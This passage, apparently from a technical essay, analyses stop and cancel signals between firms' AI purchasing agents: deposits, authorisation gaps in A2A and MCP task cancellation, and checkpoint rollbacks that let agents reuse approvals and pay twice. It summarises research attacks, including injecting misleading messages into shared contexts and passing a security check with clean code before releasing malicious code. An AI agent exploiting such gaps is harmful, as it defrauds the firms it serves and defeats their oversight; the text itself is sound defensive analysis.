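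Copyright takedown notices are an example of a signal that the receiver has little reason to question. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website is protected from liability for material if it promptly removes it after a copyright complaint, and risks losing that protection if it ignores the complaint. In a 2016 study, Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the automated notices they examined were of questionable validity.

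Some senders act in bad faith. In 2019, YouTube sued a man whom it accused of using false copyright notices to extort money from video makers. He settled for $25,000 and apologised. The law allows damages for knowingly false notices and lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice. But to keep its protection from liability, the website has to wait at least ten business days after a counter-notice before restoring the material. A supplier whose orders stopped for that long could lose the customer, so appeals against stops between firms need to be resolved within minutes.

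### Free cancellation as an option

A right to cancel for free also has a market value. Suppose a buyer orders parts for 40,000 euros, and the market price then rises or falls by 1,000 euros, with equal probability, before the free cancellation period ends. The buyer keeps its order if the price rises, and cancels and reorders at 39,000 euros if it falls. It pays 39,500 euros on average, so the supplier has given away an option worth 500 euros.

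The option to cancel for free is worth more if it lasts longer or prices move further. People rarely keep checking prices for a small saving, but an agent can check them every minute.

Agents can also reserve more capacity than they need. Suppose the buyer's agent reserves a saw slot from each of five suppliers, who then study the drawing. Each finds that it can make the parts for between 0 and 1,000 euros less than usual, with every amount equally likely, and passes the saving on. The agent keeps the best offer and cancels the other four. With *n* independent offers, the average saving is

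*1,000 × n / (n + 1)*

Reserving one supplier saves the buyer an average of 500 euros, reserving three saves 750 and reserving five saves 833. As with the earlier reservation fee, each unused reservation costs its supplier an average of 60 euros in lost work. A deposit that the buyer forfeits for each unused reservation changes how many suppliers are worth reserving.

| Deposit | Suppliers reserved | Buyer's saving after deposits | Suppliers' loss after deposits | Combined gain |
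|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 833 euros | 240 euros | 593 euros |
| 60 euros | 3 | 630 euros | 0 | 630 euros |
| 200 euros | 1 | 500 euros | 0 | 500 euros |

With a 60-euro deposit, a fourth reservation would add only 50 euros to the buyer's saving, so the agent stops at three. A deposit of 200 euros deters even useful comparisons. The best deposit roughly equals the supplier's real loss.

A deposit also makes sabotage expensive. Without one, a rival could block a saw slot all day by renewing a 20-minute reservation. With a 60-euro deposit on each reservation, blocking the slot for eight hours costs 1,440 euros, more than the 600 euros the supplier could have earned from it. An honest buyer that ordered the wrong parts will still cancel, because it loses 60 euros instead of 6,000.

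### Who may cancel an agent's task

A2A has the clearer rule on authorisation. It applies the same permission check to `CancelTask` as to every other operation. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), this check must come before any query that could reveal whether the task exists. Agno's software identifies callers by their credentials and doesn't let a user name in the request override them.

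Permissions can still be too broad. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists two general scopes, and a token with either one can call `CancelTask`. Either scope also allows registering an address for task updates, so the scopes alone can't limit a program to one of these operations.

The published Tasks extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) omits the permission check that Chang and McCaffrey required. The security company Mindgard found the omission days after the July 2026 release. Without the check, only the task identifier protects a task, and MCP lets servers treat that identifier as proof of access. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) suggests that the omission was an editing mistake, because the project's own list of test requirements still includes the missing rule.

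The published text also sets no minimum length for identifiers and doesn't specify what happens to a task when the credential that created it is revoked. If a server relies on the identifier alone, a buyer's agent whose credential has been revoked could still cancel its old orders. Mindgard advises servers to check every caller, return the same error for missing and forbidden tasks, limit failed lookups, and tie a task's lifetime to the credential's. It examined the specification, so its findings don't show how many working servers have the flaw.

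Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (*A2ABreak*, 2026) looked for weaknesses in A2A that remain even if everyone follows the specification and turns on every optional safeguard. They used language models to convert the specification into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for sequences that break a stated security goal. They confirmed 11 weaknesses. Expert reviewers upheld about 73% of what the system flagged.

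Several of the 11 flaws affect stopping, though none is in `CancelTask` itself. A task waiting for input has no time limit, so it can tie up an agent indefinitely. Agents can also wait for each other in a circle. A stream of updates may continue to deliver information after a client loses access.

Lotfi and colleagues consider two weaknesses in A2A the most severe. The first concerns contexts, the shared histories that link related tasks. A2A requires permission checks for tasks but not for contexts, so another authenticated customer who knows a context's identifier could add misleading messages to it, and might influence the buyer's later orders without accessing a protected task. The second is that a delegation chain loses track of who made the original request, so a carrier can't tell whether a request for authorisation began with the buyer. Lotfi and colleagues reported both weaknesses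 to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

### Rollback that revives a used approval

Restoring an agent to a saved checkpoint can also restore permissions it no longer has. Suppose a manager approves one payment of 40,000 euros, the agent makes it, and someone then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval. The agent again has the approval but has no record of using it.

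Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a coding agent and simulated services. They restored the agent after a payment in 10 trials, and it paid again every time. The simulated bank recognised repeat payments by their reference number, but the language model generated a new number each time. In two further trials, the agent reused a single-use approval because the approval service checked only the approval's signature. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse.

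These tests are small, but the remedy is simple. The payment provider should record used approvals on a server that the agent's rollback doesn't affect. Zheng and colleagues also propose a filter that compares each new action with a log of earlier ones, ignoring details such as reference numbers. They have not built it yet, and it would rely on a language model that could make mistakes.

In *Safe to Resume?* (August 2026), the largest study of the problem so far, Wu, Li and colleagues examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and tested five of them: LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each, 1,735 runs in all, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run.

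| Failure after the restore | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out part of the agent's own state | 67.2% |
| The checkpoint combined parts from different moments | 28.2% |
| The outside world had changed in a way that mattered | 11.4% |
| The agent made a different decision when it repeated a step | 67.7% |
| The agent forgot an action that still had effects outside | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change a task's outcome as relevant to security, so the high percentages don't mean that two thirds of restores are open to attack. The last row probably understates the risk for purchases, because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

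They also built three complete attacks without tampering with any checkpoint. In one, an agent passed a security check with a clean version of its code, then released malicious code under that check. In another, a mail-forwarding rule meant for a test mailbox ended up on a real one. In the third, an agent made two payments under one approval. They then sampled 30 of the failures found in the benchmark runs and exploited all of them.

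Saving more of the agent's state helps only partly. E2B, which stores the whole computing environment, avoided the first two failures but not the others. Changing the order of steps doesn't solve the problem either. In 96 test workflows interrupted between an outside action and saving its record, recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 cases when the agent acted first, and in 93 when it saved first. Wu and colleagues recommend idempotency keys, transactions or lasting records of outside actions. They also advise replacing references such as "now" or "current state", whose meaning changes after a restore, with a specific time or version.

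*Resume Means Resume* (2026) presents a test for whether saved workflows resume correctly. It applies the test to five frameworks and provides a fix that works where the frameworks save their checkpoints.

### When to obey a doubtful signal

A receiver that can't be sure whether a stop signal is justified has to compare two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *M* the cost of a missed stop and *W* the cost of a wrongful one. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

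*p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + M)*

| Response | Wrongful stop costs | Missed stop costs | Stop if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one order for half an hour | 100 euros | 6,000 euros | 1.6% |
| Pause all the buyer's orders for two hours | 1,000 euros | 12,000 euros | 7.7% |
| Close the buyer's account for a week | 30,000 euros | 40,000 euros | 43% |

If anyone can send the supplier a stop signal and only 5% of signals are justified, the supplier should hold the single order but not pause the rest. If it accepts only signed signals and half of those are justified, even closing the account for a week passes the test, although a shorter stop may prevent the same loss more cheaply.

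This calculation gives the best result for all firms together. A supplier that doesn't pay for the buyer's delays has a *W* of nearly zero and will stop at the slightest suspicion, much as websites readily remove content when they receive takedown notices. If the contract makes the supplier pay for careless stops, its threshold moves closer to the one in the table.

### What the defences cost in an emergency

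Suppose the buyer's restocking agent is placing 10 faulty orders a minute when someone sends a genuine stop signal. Each minute of delay that a defence adds lets 10 more orders through. The figures for human approvers assume that the system alerts all of them at once and that their response times are independent and exponentially distributed, with a mean of five minutes.

| Defence | Delay to a genuine stop | Extra orders |
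|---|---|---|
| Signature, limited scope, expiry and single-use number | Under a second | 0 |
| Automatic query back to the sender | About 2 seconds | 0 or 1 |
| One signal a minute per sender | None for the first, up to a minute for the next | Up to 10 |
| One named approver | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Two approvers, both required | 7.5 minutes | 75 |
| Any two of three approvers | 4.2 minutes | 42 |
| Deposit paid in advance | None | 0 |
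| Penalty for false alarms | None, unless the sender hesitates | Depends on the sender |
| Easy stop and harder resume | None | 0 |
| Logs | None | 0 |

Signatures and single-use numbers add little enough overhead to require on every signal. They prevent forgery and replay, but they don't stop a legitimate sender from acting in bad faith, or a thief with the carrier's key from signing anything. Limited scope and a short expiry reduce the damage in those cases. Circuit breakers should count only failures that the supplier can trace to the buyer by a valid signature, so that nobody else can trigger a cut-off.

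Rate limits need more care because false alarms can delay a genuine one. If the supplier's staff take two minutes to review each alarm and 60 false ones arrive before the carrier's genuine alarm, it waits two hours, and 1,200 faulty orders get through. If staff instead reviewed one alarm from each known sender in turn, they would reach the carrier's within minutes. An attacker with many identities can defeat this, so the supplier should give priority to firms it has a contract with.

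Any two of three approvers respond faster on average than one named person, because there is no need to wait for the slowest. But even 42 orders is a lot, and if all three are asleep the delay could be hours. It is better to stop the orders first and ask for approval afterwards. One signed signal from any of the four firms would hold the orders immediately, and two of three approvers would then decide whether the hold should continue. A false alarm would usually delay the orders by only a few minutes. To prevent repeated abuse, if the approvers reject a firm's hold, that firm should need their consent to hold the same orders again.

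Resuming a transaction should be harder than stopping it, because an attacker who controls the buyer's agent would otherwise restart any transaction that had been stopped. A named person at the buyer could confirm the restart over a separate channel. But if confirmation takes too long, each false stop does more damage, which makes false stops more attractive to a competitor.

A penalty for false alarms deters abuse if it is larger than the sender's gain divided by the chance of being caught. If a competitor gains 1,000 euros from a pause and is caught half the time, the penalty must be more than 2,000 euros. The same penalty could also make the carrier's dispatcher hesitate to report a real problem. If the dispatcher waits for a ninth identical order instead of calling a pause after the fifth, the pause comes at minute 32 instead of minute 16, and by then the first order has reached the saw.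 A sender should therefore be penalized or lose its deposit only if it had no reasonable ground for the alarm.

To judge whether a signal was abused, the firms need a record of who sent it, why, and what the sender could see at the time. AG2's *tasks and push*, part of the agent framework's documentation, shows a cancellation that sends the server a reason such as "operator override". The caller can write any reason, so the server should store it with the identity it has verified. The server should also log the signals it refused, because a series of failed attempts may be the first sign of an attack. Each firm should keep its own copy of the record where agents cannot change it and rollbacks cannot erase it.
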